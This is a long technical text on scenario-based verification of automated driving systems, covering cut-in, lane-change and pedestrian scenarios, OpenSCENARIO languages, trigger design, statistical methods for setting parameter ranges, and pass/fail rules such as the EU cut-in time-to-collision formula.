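A scenario can pass the physical check and still not be useful. Neurohr and Möhlmann (2022), in *Scenario-based Verification and Validation of Automated Transportation Systems*, give a small logical scenario in which the ego vehicle approaches an obstacle at 100–150 km/h. Both are between 80 and 100 m along the road, with the ego vehicle behind the obstacle, so they are at most 20 m apart. Stopping from 100 km/h on a dry road takes about 49 m, so if the obstacle is stationary, braking cannot prevent a collision in any instance. This is intended, because the verbal description ends in a collision, but every vehicle would fail the scenario if it were used as a test of braking. In the verbal description, the ego vehicle also drives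 below 100 km/h, whereas the range starts at 100. Such mistakes are easy to make when the same encounter is written in several forms, and an engineer can catch them by comparing the finished table with the original sentence.

### The ego vehicle's own lane change

"Lane change" can mean a cut-in by another car or a manoeuvre by the ego vehicle, and the two need different parameters. In a cut-in, the tester sets the gap and the sideways speed. When the ego vehicle changes lanes, the ADS controls the timing and sideways speed, so both are results of the test. The tester can only create a situation that calls for a lane change and place traffic around the ego vehicle.

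The ego vehicle is in the right lane of the motorway behind a slower vehicle, and a faster car is approaching in the left lane. The approaching car holds its speed until the ego vehicle crosses the lane marking, and one second later it brakes at 3 m/s².

| Parameter | Unit | Range | Concrete instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle at the start | km/h | 80–130 | 100 |
| Amount by which the vehicle ahead is slower | km/h | 10–50 | 30 |
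| Distance to the vehicle ahead at the start | m | 60–150 | 100 |
| Amount by which the approaching car is faster | km/h | 0–60 | 36 |
| Its distance behind the ego vehicle at the start | m | 10–150 | 60 |

The ego vehicle would reach the slower vehicle after 12 seconds, and the approaching car would draw level with the ego vehicle after six. If the ego vehicle pulls out at once, changing lanes as quickly as the car in the cut-in instance, the approaching car slows down with about 20 m to spare. If the ego vehicle waits three seconds and then pulls out without speeding up, the approaching car hits it. After seven seconds the lane is clear. The ADS could also slow the ego vehicle down and stay in its lane, in which case the test has no lane change to evaluate.

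*Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports this last outcome in tests where the CARLA simulator's autopilot met a stationary obstacle while another vehicle approached in the next lane. At the two lower speeds, the autopilot sometimes changed lanes too late and collided with the approaching vehicle, but at the two higher speeds it did not change lanes in any configuration. The higher-speed runs show that the autopilot is overcautious at those speeds, but they provide no evidence of how safely it would change lanes.

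A deadline helps to distinguish a late lane change from a failure to change lanes. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles in Lane-Change Scenarios* (2020), the ego vehicle has 300 m and 30 seconds to move left among three other vehicles, and succeeds when its whole body is in the new lane. On a motorway, it would reach the distance limit first, since it would cover 300 m in less than 11 seconds at 100 km/h.

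Shinde and colleagues also work through a lane change by the ego vehicle at night in the rain, on a three-lane road with 3.6 m lanes and a friction coefficient of 0.6. An obstacle prompts the ego vehicle to move into the centre lane, where another vehicle is cutting in with an initial time to collision (TTC) of 1.5 seconds. TTC is the time until two road users would collide if their speeds and paths did not change. Shinde and colleagues call the result a concrete scenario, but a simulator needs both the distance and the closing speed, and a TTC of 1.5 seconds could mean 15 m at 10 m/s or 30 m at 20 m/s.

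### A pedestrian crossing, with and without an obstructed view

Pedestrians rarely cross motorways, so the crossing scenario belongs to a different ODD, for city streets. The street is straight and dry, with no marked crossing. A pedestrian steps off the kerb on the ego vehicle's side and walks straight across at a constant speed. In the obstructed version, a tall van is parked against the kerb and the pedestrian steps out just in front of it.

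| Parameter | Unit | Range | Open view | Obstructed view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle | km/h | 20–50 | 36 | 36 |
| Walking speed | m/s | 0.8–2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Distance from the kerb to the ego vehicle's path | m | 2.5–3.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Planned point of impact (0 = near edge of the ego vehicle's front, 1 = far edge) | none | 0–1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Width of the parked van | m | 1.7–2.2 | no van | 2 |

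These are two logical scenarios, since the van adds a fifth variable. An obvious alternative to the planned point of impact would be the ego vehicle's distance when the pedestrian sets off. But if that distance varied independently of the two speeds, the pedestrian would often cross long before the ego vehicle arrived, or after it had passed. With the point of impact as a parameter, every instance is on a collision course unless the ego vehicle reacts. The pedestrian reaches that point after

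T = (k + pb)/u

seconds, where k is the distance from the kerb to the ego vehicle's path, p the point of impact, b the width of the ego vehicle and u the walking speed. For an ego vehicle 1.8 m wide, the table gives 2.6 seconds, so the pedestrian has to set off when the ego vehicle is 26 m away. With the slowest pedestrian and the fastest ego vehicle this distance grows to 92 m, and the engineer has to provide a long enough stretch of road.

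With an open view, an ego vehicle that takes one second to react has 16 m left and can stop by braking at 3.1 m/s². With the van in place, the pedestrian stays hidden for the first 2 m and comes into view only 1.3 seconds before the planned impact. After one second of reaction time, the ego vehicle has less than 3 m left and would need to brake at nearly 19 m/s², more than twice what a dry road allows. To stop in time, it would have to pass the van at about 15 km/h or less.

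The obstructed version therefore tests whether the ADS slows down before a pedestrian is visible. Whoever sets the pass rule must decide whether it is reasonable to require this. The scenario only has to specify the situation precisely enough for them to decide.

### Abstract scenarios

In a logical scenario, only what the tester lists may vary, whereas in an abstract scenario the tester writes down in formal logic what must be true, and everything else may vary. An abstract cut-in might require only that another vehicle starts in a neighbouring lane and is later in the ego vehicle's lane, less than 80 m ahead. The other vehicle could then be a lorry, the road could bend, and there could be five more cars around.

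*Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* has a more elaborate example, in which two cars approach a cyclist who is crossing the street from behind a row of three parked vehicles. The road is 150 m long, the ego vehicle starts at 50 km/h, and the car behind it starts within 10 km/h of that speed. The scenario does not specify the cyclist's speed.

Neurohr and colleagues prove that abstract scenarios can describe sets of events that no logical scenario can, but the proof depends on different sizes of infinity, and they expect the result to make little difference in practice. The difference in compactness matters more. Suppose the other car may or may not brake in each of the 20 seconds after a cut-in. An abstract scenario covers all 2²⁰ possibilities (about a million) with one short formula, whereas a logical scenario needs 20 on/off parameters.

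Concrete instances are harder to find for an abstract scenario than for a logical one. When a logical scenario has independent parameters, a program picks a value from each range, and Neurohr and colleagues note that it can produce thousands of instances in seconds. For an abstract scenario, a solver has to search for complete courses of events that satisfy all the constraints together. It also tends to produce similar solutions unless the tester intervenes, for example by adding a constraint after each solution that rules it out, or by restarting the solver with a different random seed.

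An abstract scenario is better for recognising an encounter in recorded traffic, because a program can check the recording against its constraints. With a logical scenario, the program would have to work out which parameter values could have produced the recording. Neurohr and colleagues therefore suggest logical scenarios for generalising from data and abstract ones for expert knowledge such as traffic rules.

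### The two OpenSCENARIO languages

ASAM publishes two languages under the name OpenSCENARIO. According to ASAM (2026), the XML format is mainly for predictable, highly precise scenarios, and the DSL (domain-specific language) is mainly for large-scale testing. The current versions are XML 1.4.0 (May 2026) and DSL 2.2.0 (March 2026).

In XML, an engineer writes the cut-in as a sequence of actions and the conditions that trigger them. The scenario file contains named parameters with default values, and a separate file gives their ranges or probability distributions. ASAM counts the two files together as a logical scenario. The scenario file can include simple arithmetic, so the engineer can define the other car's speed as the ego vehicle's speed minus the speed difference.

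The 20 km/h minimum is harder to specify because, according to ASAM's *Parameter value distribution file*, distributions for single parameters are independent of one another. ASAM's *Expressions* advises against putting checks in the scenario file. An engineer can instead list the permitted combinations, or have the program that draws the values reject combinations that break the constraint.

The DSL handles both logical and abstract scenarios. Its "keep" statements can restrict a value to a range, as in a logical scenario, or relate several values to each other, so the 20 km/h minimum takes one line. ASAM's *Parameter distributions* shows how to specify a set of speeds from 5 to 60 in steps of 5. In an abstract scenario, the user can also ask for any road with at least two lanes and any emergency vehicle, and let the software choose.

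This freedom makes results harder to reproduce. ASAM warns that the more abstract a scenario is, the less likely another user is to get exactly the same instances. Even a precise XML scenario can turn out differently in different simulators.

### What RoadLogic showed about generating instances

The DSL standard leaves tool makers to work out how to turn an abstract scenario into a simulation. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* presents RoadLogic, to its authors' knowledge the first open-source program to do this. RoadLogic first converts the scenario into a sequence of conditions. A solver then plans the encounter in whole time steps on a coarse grid, with cells one metre long and one lane wide. A motion planner turns the plan into drivable paths and simulates them, and a monitor checks the recorded run against the original conditions. *Traffic Scenario Orchestration from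 Language via Constraint Satisfaction* (2026) also treats scenario generation as a search for movements that satisfy logical constraints.

The RoadLogic team tried seven scenarios, including following, overtaking and avoiding a parked car. They first left all the choices to the solver and generated ten runs of each scenario. All 70 runs met their specification, but they were very similar because the solver typically changed only the last step of the previous plan to produce a new one. The team then randomized quantities such as the starting distances before each search, and generated 50 instances of each scenario. These runs varied much more, but some broke the specification and others timed out. Timeouts were especially common in an overtaking scenario with an extra rule about lanes.

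One simulation run met every specified condition for overtaking without being an overtaking manoeuvre. The specification required the first car to start behind the second in the same lane, then be in a lane to its left, and finally be ahead of it in the same lane. In the run, the first car moved left and stayed there, and the second car moved left behind it. The specification omitted its author's assumption that the second car would keep to its lane, so the team added this as a constraint, which fixed the problem.

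The monitor could not have caught this because it checked the run against the same incomplete specification, so somebody has to watch a sample of the generated runs. This also applies to logical scenarios, which Hungar compares to programs that nobody gets right on the first attempt.

RoadLogic's motion planner drove every car in these simulations towards the points in the plan. The perfect result in the first experiment therefore does not apply to a test in which an independent ADS drives one of the cars without access to the plan.

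### When the ego vehicle reacts before the encounter

In *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) simulated a cut-in from recorded motorway traffic, with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, controlling the ego vehicle. When the other car began to move over, the gap was 7 m in the recording and about 36 m in the simulation. Bi and colleagues explain that Apollo detected the other car and braked. However, much of the difference must have arisen before the lane change began, since the gap was already about 36 m at that point.

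At the same closing speed, a gap five times as long needs only a fifth of the braking. A report that Apollo passed the 7 m cut-in would be wrong, because that cut-in never took place. Bi and colleagues had the same problem when they tested Apollo's following, because Apollo never came closer than 120 m to the car in front. At 108 km/h, a vehicle that reacts in one second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops within 105 m, so even the hardest braking by the car in front would hardly test Apollo at 120 m.

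Timed events are usually the cause. GeoScenario's *Scenario Orchestration* gives the example of a pedestrian who starts to cross ten seconds into the run. In the open-view scenario above, suppose the ego vehicle should be 26 m away at that moment but has been driving at 32 km/h instead of 36 km/h. It is then about 11 m further back than planned, and by the time it arrives, the pedestrian has cleared its path by more than a metre.

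The remedy is to trigger events by what the ego vehicle does. The cut-in can begin when the gap shrinks to 25 m, and the pedestrian can start crossing when the ego vehicle is 2.6 seconds away at its current speed. *Parameterisation of lane-change scenarios from real-world data* (2022) starts its cut-ins at a set distance from the ego vehicle. In GeoScenario, the ego vehicle can activate a trigger but can never be its target, because the tester controls only the ADS's starting conditions and destination.

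ASAM's *Conditions and triggers* explains how triggers work in OpenSCENARIO XML. The engineer combines conditions into groups, and the trigger fires when every condition in at least one group is true. The engineer can also make a condition fire only when it changes from false to true. This setting causes a problem in the cut-in if both cars have the same speed, which the table permits. The gap then never shrinks, so the car has to start at the planned 25 m. The condition "gap is 25 m or less" is therefore true from the beginning and never changes from false to true, so the car never cuts in. These instances need a separate trigger, such as a fixed time.

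A trigger based on the gap controls the gap but not the speed difference. If the ego vehicle has slowed from 110 to 95 km/h by the time the gap reaches 25 m, the speed difference is 15 km/h instead of 30, and avoiding the collision takes a quarter of the braking. If it slows to 80 km/h before then, the gap stops closing and the trigger is never reached.

To get both values right, the other road user must adjust to the ego vehicle. *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-based Testing* (2022) uses a simulated driver who keeps re-planning to reach a chosen gap and relative speed at the end of the cut-in. Each plan still assumes that the ego vehicle will hold its current speed. OpenSCENARIO XML has an action that adjusts a road user's speed so that the road user reaches one point when the ego vehicle reaches another. In ASAM's *Synchronized arrival to intersection*, a waiting car sets off when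 the ego vehicle comes within 70 m and times its approach so that both reach the junction together. The University of Waterloo's *EURO NCAP Crash Avoidance Scenarios* includes an algorithm that forces pedestrians and vehicles onto a collision course, for scenarios from the 2026 tests of Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme.

The adjustment has to stop before the reaction under test begins. If a pedestrian keeps adjusting to arrive at the same time as the ego vehicle while it brakes, slowing down does not help, and the vehicle can fail the test despite responding correctly.

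Forcing the encounter also discards information about how well the ADS avoids it. An ADS that drops back when it detects a slow car drifting towards the lane marking is driving well, but a test that restores the 25 m gap doesn't record this as a success. Engineers need forced encounters to find out how the ADS performs at a given point in the parameter space, and unforced ones to find out how often its own driving leads to that point.

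Some reactions by the ego vehicle change the scenario. In the cut-in, for example, it might move into the right lane instead of braking. Hungar splits the scenario at that point into two versions, one that stops the run if the ego vehicle changes lanes and one that stops it if the ego vehicle does not, so that each describes a single sequence of events. An engineer should count a stopped run as not carried out, rather than as a pass or a failure. For a completed run, the engineer should record the gap and speeds that actually occurred, so Bi and colleagues' run would count as a test at 36 m.

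## Setting parameter ranges and probabilities

The ranges in the cut-in table were illustrative, but a manufacturer has to defend every figure to an assessor. A range that is too narrow leaves out encounters that will happen on the road, while one that is too wide includes encounters that will never happen, some of which no vehicle could survive.

### Where the numbers come from

No single source supplies all the limits. For the cut-in, an engineer might justify them as follows.

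| Parameter | Range | Reason for the lower limit | Reason for the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ego vehicle | 60–130 km/h | Slower traffic has its own scenario | ODD |
| Amount by which the other car is slower | 0–60 km/h | Definition of the scenario | Recorded traffic |
| Gap when the lane change begins | 5–80 m | Recorded traffic, extended downwards | The ego vehicle has ample time to react |
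| Average sideways speed | 0.5–2 m/s | Recorded traffic | Recorded traffic, checked against tyre grip |
| Lane width | 3.5–3.75 m | Road design standards | Road design standards |
| Braking after the lane change | 0–6 m/s² | The other car may not brake | Recorded traffic and accidents, checked against tyre grip |

The ODD includes little about how the other car moves, and tyre grip sets only an upper limit on its braking, about 7.8 m/s². An engineer can't tell from either whether braking at 6 m/s² is routine or extremely rare.

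Recorded traffic can supply parameter ranges and probabilities for common behaviour. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) searched drone recordings of about 110,000 vehicles on German motorways and found 2,992 cut-ins. Only 362 of these involved a car that cut in less than two seconds ahead and was more than 5 per cent slower than the vehicle behind it. The recordings contained no collisions or near-collisions, so de Gelder and Op den Camp created dangerous encounters by shortening the time gaps in steps down to 0.2 seconds.

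Accident records cover the dangerous end of the parameter ranges but omit every encounter in which a driver braked in time, so they cannot be used to estimate how often a hard cut-in ends safely. Investigators also have to reconstruct speeds and gaps afterwards, often from incomplete evidence.

Some figures can be taken directly from regulations. Under the European Commission's 2022 text, a fully automated vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h in town or on rural roads must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h. The duty to avoid a collision ends at that speed, but many people cross faster. The crossing scenario includes pedestrian speeds up to 2 m/s (7.2 km/h). A range that stopped at the legal limit would not test how the vehicle responds to someone running.

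### "Reasonably foreseeable" as a cut-off

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane-keeping systems on motorways, prohibits collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". A collision is preventable if a simulated competent driver would avoid it, and foreseeable if the encounter is likely enough. The foreseeability condition limits the parameter ranges. The regulation's guidance lists parameters for cut-ins and for braking by the vehicle ahead. Its example charts stop at an ego speed of 60 km/h, where the range in the cut-in table begins, although the regulation now allows speeds up to 130 km/h.

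ISO 34502, an international framework for scenario-based safety evaluation, uses the same criterion. Its scope, as published by BSI, includes limited-access highways and excludes misuse. The Japanese car industry's framework, JAMA's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework Ver4.0*, applies the criterion to Japanese highways. Its chapter on the reasonably foreseeable range includes a logical scenario for cut-ins.

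None of this helps an engineer until somebody decides how rare an encounter must be before it stops being foreseeable. de Gelder and Op den Camp (2023), in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*, express the cut-off as a rate per hour of driving, ε. They choose the range so that

n × (1 − P) = ε,

where n is the number of such encounters per hour and P the probability that an encounter lies inside the range. Many different ranges satisfy the equation, because an engineer can widen one parameter and narrow another.

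The data came from 20 experienced drivers who each drove a 50 km route six times, for a total of 63 hours. The recordings contained 297 cut-ins, or 4.7 an hour. If one unforeseen cut-in every ten hours is acceptable (ε = 0.1), the range has to contain 97.9 per cent of cut-ins. One such range starts at a gap of 3.1 m and a speed ratio of 0.7, with the other car travelling at 70 per cent of the ego vehicle's speed. If only one every 100 hours is acceptable, the range starts at a gap of 0.9 m and a speed ratio of 0.1.

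Even the stricter threshold is lax for a fleet. If 10,000 vehicles each drive for an hour a day, they will have 100 encounters a day that the manufacturer treated as unforeseeable. Lowering the threshold ε requires more data, which de Gelder and Op den Camp estimate at roughly 1/ε hours. The Commission's text suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative target for market introduction. Setting ε that low would take about ten million hours of recordings. Most encounters outside a range are not fatal, so ε can be higher than this, but no source gives an agreed value.

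The result also depends on the statistical method. De Gelder and Op den Camp recorded 1,300 episodes in which the vehicle ahead braked, and estimated the upper limit of its average braking in two ways. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve on every recorded episode and sums the curves. Extreme value theory uses only the highest values, here the top tenth, and fits them with a curve designed for tails.

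| Acceptable rate outside the range | Limit from kernel density | Limit from extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10 hours | 3.01 m/s² | 2.34 m/s² |
| One in 100 hours | 5.41 m/s² | 3.36 m/s² |

The gap between the two limits in the last row affects how hard the ego vehicle must brake. If the vehicle ahead in the earlier example of following at 108 km/h instead brakes to a standstill at 3.36 m/s², the ego vehicle has to brake at 3.0 m/s² to avoid a collision. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 5.41 m/s², the ego vehicle has to brake at 4.6 m/s². De Gelder and Op den Camp warn that their kernel estimate may be imprecise beyond the most extreme recorded values, because the shape of the bell curve then determines the result. Extreme value theory is better justified there, but it usually handles only one parameter at a time.

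Under EU law set out by the European Commission, manufacturers must provide evidence for the assumptions behind their parameters, such as data collection campaigns, accident data and realistic evaluations of driving behaviour. For critical scenarios, the values should cover what is reasonably foreseeable and should not be limited to those in existing databases. If no other vehicle has cut in, the ADS must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes as hard as it can, however unlikely such braking is. On a dry road that means about 7.8 m/s², well above all four limits in the table.

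### Six ranges at 99 per cent

A common shortcut is to set each range separately so that it contains 99 per cent of the recorded values. According to de Gelder and Op den Camp, Nakamura and colleagues took this approach in 2022. They fitted a beta distribution, a flexible curve between two fixed end points, to each parameter and assumed the parameters were independent.

With six independent parameters, the probability that a cut-in lies inside all six ranges is

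0.99⁶ = 0.941,

so about 6 per cent of cut-ins fall outside the box. At 4.7 cut-ins an hour, the vehicle would meet one of them every three and a half hours or so. An assessor who read "99 per cent" beside every parameter could easily miss this.

For the box to contain 99 per cent of cut-ins, each range has to contain 99.83 per cent of its parameter's values. Among 297 recorded cut-ins, the expected number beyond such a limit is only 0.5, so the engineer would have to guess the shape of the distribution's tail.

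Correlation between the parameters can make the share of cut-ins outside the ranges smaller than independence implies, but hardly any larger. If the same 1 per cent of cut-ins were extreme in all six parameters, only that 1 per cent would fall outside. At worst, a different 1 per cent would be extreme in each parameter, and the total would be 6 per cent. Independence is therefore a cautious assumption for setting the ranges. It causes much larger errors when engineers use it to generate encounters or to estimate how often they happen.

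### Fitting a joint distribution

Suppose half of a set of recorded encounters come from congestion, at 20 km/h with gaps of 5 m, and half from free-flowing traffic, at 120 km/h with gaps of 40 m. A program that draws speed and gap independently will combine 120 km/h with a 5 m gap a quarter of the time. The vehicles are then 0.15 seconds apart, a shorter time than any in the data. Another quarter of the draws will combine 20 km/h with 40 m, so half of the generated encounters have combinations that never occurred in the data, and the real combinations appear only half as often as they should.

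A joint distribution avoids this by describing all the parameters together. One way to build it is with a copula, which separates how each parameter varies from how the parameters go together. The engineer first extracts the encounters from the recordings and fits a curve to each parameter alone. Next, every value is replaced by its rank, so a gap larger than 30 per cent of the recorded gaps becomes 0.3. The copula is a function c fitted to these ranks, and the joint density is

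f(x₁, …, x_d) = f₁(x₁) × … × f_d(x_d) × c(u₁, …, u_d),

where f₁ to f_d are the separate curves and u₁ to u_d the ranks. If the parameters are independent, c equals 1 everywhere. Otherwise, c is the factor by which an independent model gets the frequency of an encounter wrong.

That factor can be large even when the correlation looks small. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) fits a Gaussian copula, which uses one correlation for each pair of parameters, to fleet data on vehicles intruding into the lane. The correlation between the intruder's offset and the depth of its intrusion is 0.24. Under this copula, both values fall in their highest tenth in 1.9 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent if they were independent. Both fall in their highest hundredth about four times as often as they would if independent. The error from assuming independence therefore grows towards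 the extremes, where most of the dangerous encounters are.

*Estimating the Joint Probability of Scenario Parameters with Gaussian Mixture Copula Models* (Reichenbächer, Rank and colleagues, 2025) uses reports that Mercedes-Benz cars send when their assistance systems detect a critical situation, if the customer has agreed. The reports cover 13.6 million episodes of emergency braking by the car ahead and 4.1 million of a similar scenario that follows Regulation 157 more closely. The emergency-braking scenario has four parameters: the ego vehicle's speed, the time gap, the sideways offset of the car ahead and its braking. The other scenario has five, including how quickly the braking builds up.

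Three probability models for the scenario parameters were compared. A Gaussian mixture adds several bell-shaped distributions together. A Gaussian copula allows each parameter a distribution of any shape, but it can only represent two parameters as rising together or moving in opposite directions across their whole range. A Gaussian mixture copula also allows any shape for each parameter, but it uses a mixture to model the dependence between parameters. One measure of fit was the Sinkhorn distance, which is roughly the effort needed to move points drawn from the model onto the recorded ones, so lower is better.

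| Model | Emergency braking | Regulation 157 braking |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 0.54 | 1.65 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.51 | 11.8 |
| Gaussian mixture copula | 0.44 | 1.69 |

The plain copula did badly on the second scenario. By the other measure, log-likelihood, the mixture gave a typical recorded episode about 14 times the probability density that the copula did. The copula was faster to fit, taking 15 seconds while the other two models took about five or six minutes. The two measures rank these simpler models differently for emergency braking, where the mixture has the better log-likelihood. Both measures average over all episodes, so a good score is weak evidence that a model represents the rarest ones accurately.

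In the recordings, drivers leave shorter time gaps at higher speeds. Replacing the gap in metres with a time gap, as in the following scenario, therefore weakens the dependence on speed but doesn't remove it.

These distributions describe only critical situations. They can show how hard the car ahead brakes once an assistance system has raised the alarm, but not how often such situations occur per hour. Estimating a failure rate from such a distribution also requires that hourly rate, which Reichenbächer and colleagues note could be added from other data.

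*Modeling Stochastic Data Using Copulas For Application in Validation of Autonomous Driving* (2022) names weather, road quality and visibility as possible additional parameters, and notes that extracting them and their interactions would take more hours of recorded driving.

### Probabilities for the whole ODD

An ODD states which conditions are allowed but not how common they are. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, argues that testers of systems that learn from data need both, because these systems always make some mistakes and the test result is a percentage. In the paper's example, a program recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester with 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 per cent accuracy, while a tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 per cent. In Germany, which has about four cats to every three dogs, the correct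 figure is 90.7 per cent. Similarly, if an ADS copes better on dry roads than on wet ones, its pass rate depends on the proportion of tests run on wet roads.

The usual tool for such probabilities is a Bayesian network, in which each attribute has a table listing its probabilities for every combination of values of the attributes that influence it. The tables quickly become unmanageable. If the road surface depends on four attributes with five values each, its table has 625 rows, and adding a sixth value to one of those attributes adds 125 more.

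Wiesbrock instead proposes entering only how common each value is overall and a function for each dependency. An algorithm then computes the complete network. Engineers can use the network to draw test cases in realistic proportions or to check whether existing test data are balanced.

The overall frequencies do not determine how often conditions occur together. If it rains for 10 per cent of the driving time and is dark for 30 per cent, rain and darkness could coincide for between 0 and 10 per cent of the time, or 3 per cent if they are independent. The function that somebody enters in the model determines this figure, so it needs evidence just as the ranges do, and Wiesbrock suggests comparing the finished model with real statistics. The worked example is obstacle detection for automatic trains. A motorway model would also have to represent dense traffic, whose behaviour depends on the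 weather and the time of day.

### Data from other roads and other drivers

Even a large data set can fail to represent the traffic in an ODD. De Gelder and Op den Camp's 63 hours of recordings came from one route, in daylight and good weather, and they caution that the ranges hold only for an ODD that matches. The motorway ODD allows moderate rain and doesn't exclude darkness, so it would need further recordings. Such gaps are hard to notice later. *Tagging Real-World Scenarios for the Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2020) draws test cases only from the overlap between the ODD and the available scenarios, so any part of the ODD that the scenarios miss gets no tests.

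Borrowing data from another country carries a similar risk. Zlocki, Konig and colleagues (2022) compared cut-ins and braking on Japanese and German highways, and Taourarti, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Car-Following Dynamics*, compared following and braking across ten data sets from several countries. *Comparison of Japanese and German data for internationally harmonized automated driving safety* (2022) discusses which parts of a standard should be the same everywhere and which each country should set. Limits set by tyre grip can be shared, but limits on speed differences and gaps depend on local speed limits and driving habits. Such comparisons also need care because the instruments differ. The German recordings in Zlocki and colleagues' study came from drones and the Japanese ones from fixed cameras and instrumented cars, and measurement error alone can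 make a distribution look wider.

The choice of parameters can also distort the data, so a test can give the wrong result even when the ranges are good. In Regulation 157's guidance, the car cutting in is assumed to hold its speed, but real drivers often speed up or slow down as they change lanes. When de Gelder and Op den Camp replaced recorded encounters with simplified versions, some simulated drivers passed the original and failed the simplified version, or the reverse.

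The hardest problem is that most recordings show human drivers reacting to each other. At 108 km/h, an ADS that keeps a two-second gap leaves 60 m ahead, while a driver who keeps a one-second gap leaves 30 m. A 5 m long car that moves into the middle of the gap is then 27.5 m ahead of the ADS but only 12.5 m ahead of the human driver. Estimates based on human driving would therefore make cut-in distances too short and, since a larger gap attracts more cars, cut-ins too rare. The estimated distances could instead be too long if drivers learn that automated vehicles always give way and start to cut in more closely.

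Only recordings of the ADS in real traffic can settle this, and they don't exist when the manufacturer first sets the ranges. EU law partly accounts for this problem by requiring a manufacturer that departs from the parameters in the European Commission's text to support its assumptions with data from vehicles in service. A software update that changes how closely the vehicle follows the one ahead can make those data out of date.

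## Turning a safety property into a pass or fail rule

The safety property for the cut-in is that the ego vehicle never touches the other car. Used as a pass rule, this would fail practically any vehicle, because the ranges of the six-parameter cut-in include collisions that no braking can prevent. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 130 km/h when a car 15 m ahead, travelling 60 km/h slower, starts to move into its lane at an average sideways speed of 2 m/s. Even if the ego vehicle braked at the limit of tyre grip (7.8 m/s²) from the instant the other car began to move, it would need to close 17.8 m on that car before their speeds matched, which is more than the 15 m gap.

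Other instances end without a collision whatever the ADS does. Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024), in *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, work out when the ego vehicle gets past before the other car arrives. If both hold their speeds, this happens when

u < yΔv/(g + ℓ₁ + ℓ₂),

where u is the other car's sideways speed, y the sideways distance between the vehicles, Δv the closing speed, g the gap, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ the lengths of the vehicles. For two cars 5 m long and 1.7 m apart sideways, with a gap of 5 m and a closing speed of 60 km/h, the limit is 1.9 m/s. Almost every cut-in at that gap and closing speed would leave the other car behind the ego vehicle, so a pass there says little about the ADS.

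A usable pass rule has to state which collisions count as failures, in terms that a computer can check against a recorded run.

### From a property to a safety margin

A simulator records where each vehicle is at every time step. Let d(t) be the distance at time t from the ego vehicle's front bumper to the rear bumper of the car ahead. The safety property is then a formula over the whole run,

always d(t) > 0,

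and the safety margin is the smallest value that d(t) takes. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) lets this distance become negative after a collision, as if the cars could pass through each other, so a failed run also gets a number.

In the concrete instance of the cut-in, the ego vehicle travels at 110 km/h and the other car at 80 km/h, the gap is 25 m, and the other car brakes at 2 m/s² after changing lanes. An ego vehicle that reacts after one second and brakes at 3 m/s² has a safety margin of 4.9 m. If it brakes at 2.5 m/s², the margin is −0.7 m, which in reality would be a collision at about 3 km/h. A pass or fail result alone would not show how similar the two runs are.

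The margin of a rule with several parts is calculated from the margins of those parts. "Always" takes the minimum over time, "and" takes the smaller of two margins, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign. Since "if A, then B" means "not A, or B", a rule with an exception also has a margin. Engineers must put the parts on a common scale before combining them, because 0.2 seconds and 0.2 metres are not comparable.

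The margin can also be a time, such as time to collision (TTC), instead of a distance. However, two cars travelling 3 m apart at exactly 130 km/h have an infinite TTC even though they are in danger. The choice of margin strongly affected the grades in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026). Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, passed because it completed 108 cut-ins without a collision. The assessment then graded how cautiously it had driven, on a five-step scale from aggressive to ultra-conservative. It graded 98 of the runs ultra-conservative by minimum TTC but only 20 by minimum gap ratio, which put 18 in the two least cautious grades.

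The assessment graded two runs as aggressive on time to collision (TTC), but the vehicles in both runs overlapped lengthwise at the start, by 13 and 6 cm. Those grades probably reflect the starting positions more than the driving.

### The EU rule for cut-ins

The European Commission's 2022 text for fully automated vehicles makes the duty to avoid a cutting-in vehicle depend on the TTC when that vehicle is more than 30 cm into the ego vehicle's lane. The ADS must avoid a collision if

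TTC > v_rel/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v_rel is the closing speed, β the ego vehicle's maximum braking, ρ the time it needs to start emergency braking, and τ the time the braking takes to build up to β.

The formula follows from adding up how far the gap shrinks in each phase:

- Before braking starts, the gap shrinks by v_rel·ρ.
- While the braking builds up evenly, it shrinks by v_rel·τ − βτ²/6, and the closing speed falls by βτ/2.
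- Under full braking, it shrinks by (v_rel − βτ/2)²/(2β).

The total distance is v_rel²/(2β) + v_rel·ρ + v_rel·τ/2 − βτ²/24. Dividing it by v_rel gives a TTC that matches the Commission's formula except for the last term. With the Commission's figures, βτ²/24 is about 2 cm, so leaving it out makes no practical difference.

For most vehicles, the Commission assumes β = 6 m/s², ρ = 0.1 s and τ = 0.3 s. At a closing speed of 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), the threshold is 1.16 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 1.41 s, which corresponds to a gap of about 19.5 m. If passengers are standing or not wearing seat belts, β falls to 2.4 m/s² and τ to 0.12 s, because harder braking could throw them to the floor.

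| Closing speed | Most vehicles | Standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 0.48 s (1.3 m) | 0.74 s (2.1 m) |
| 30 km/h | 0.94 s (7.9 m) | 1.90 s (15.8 m) |
| 50 km/h | 1.41 s (19.5 m) | 3.05 s (42.4 m) |
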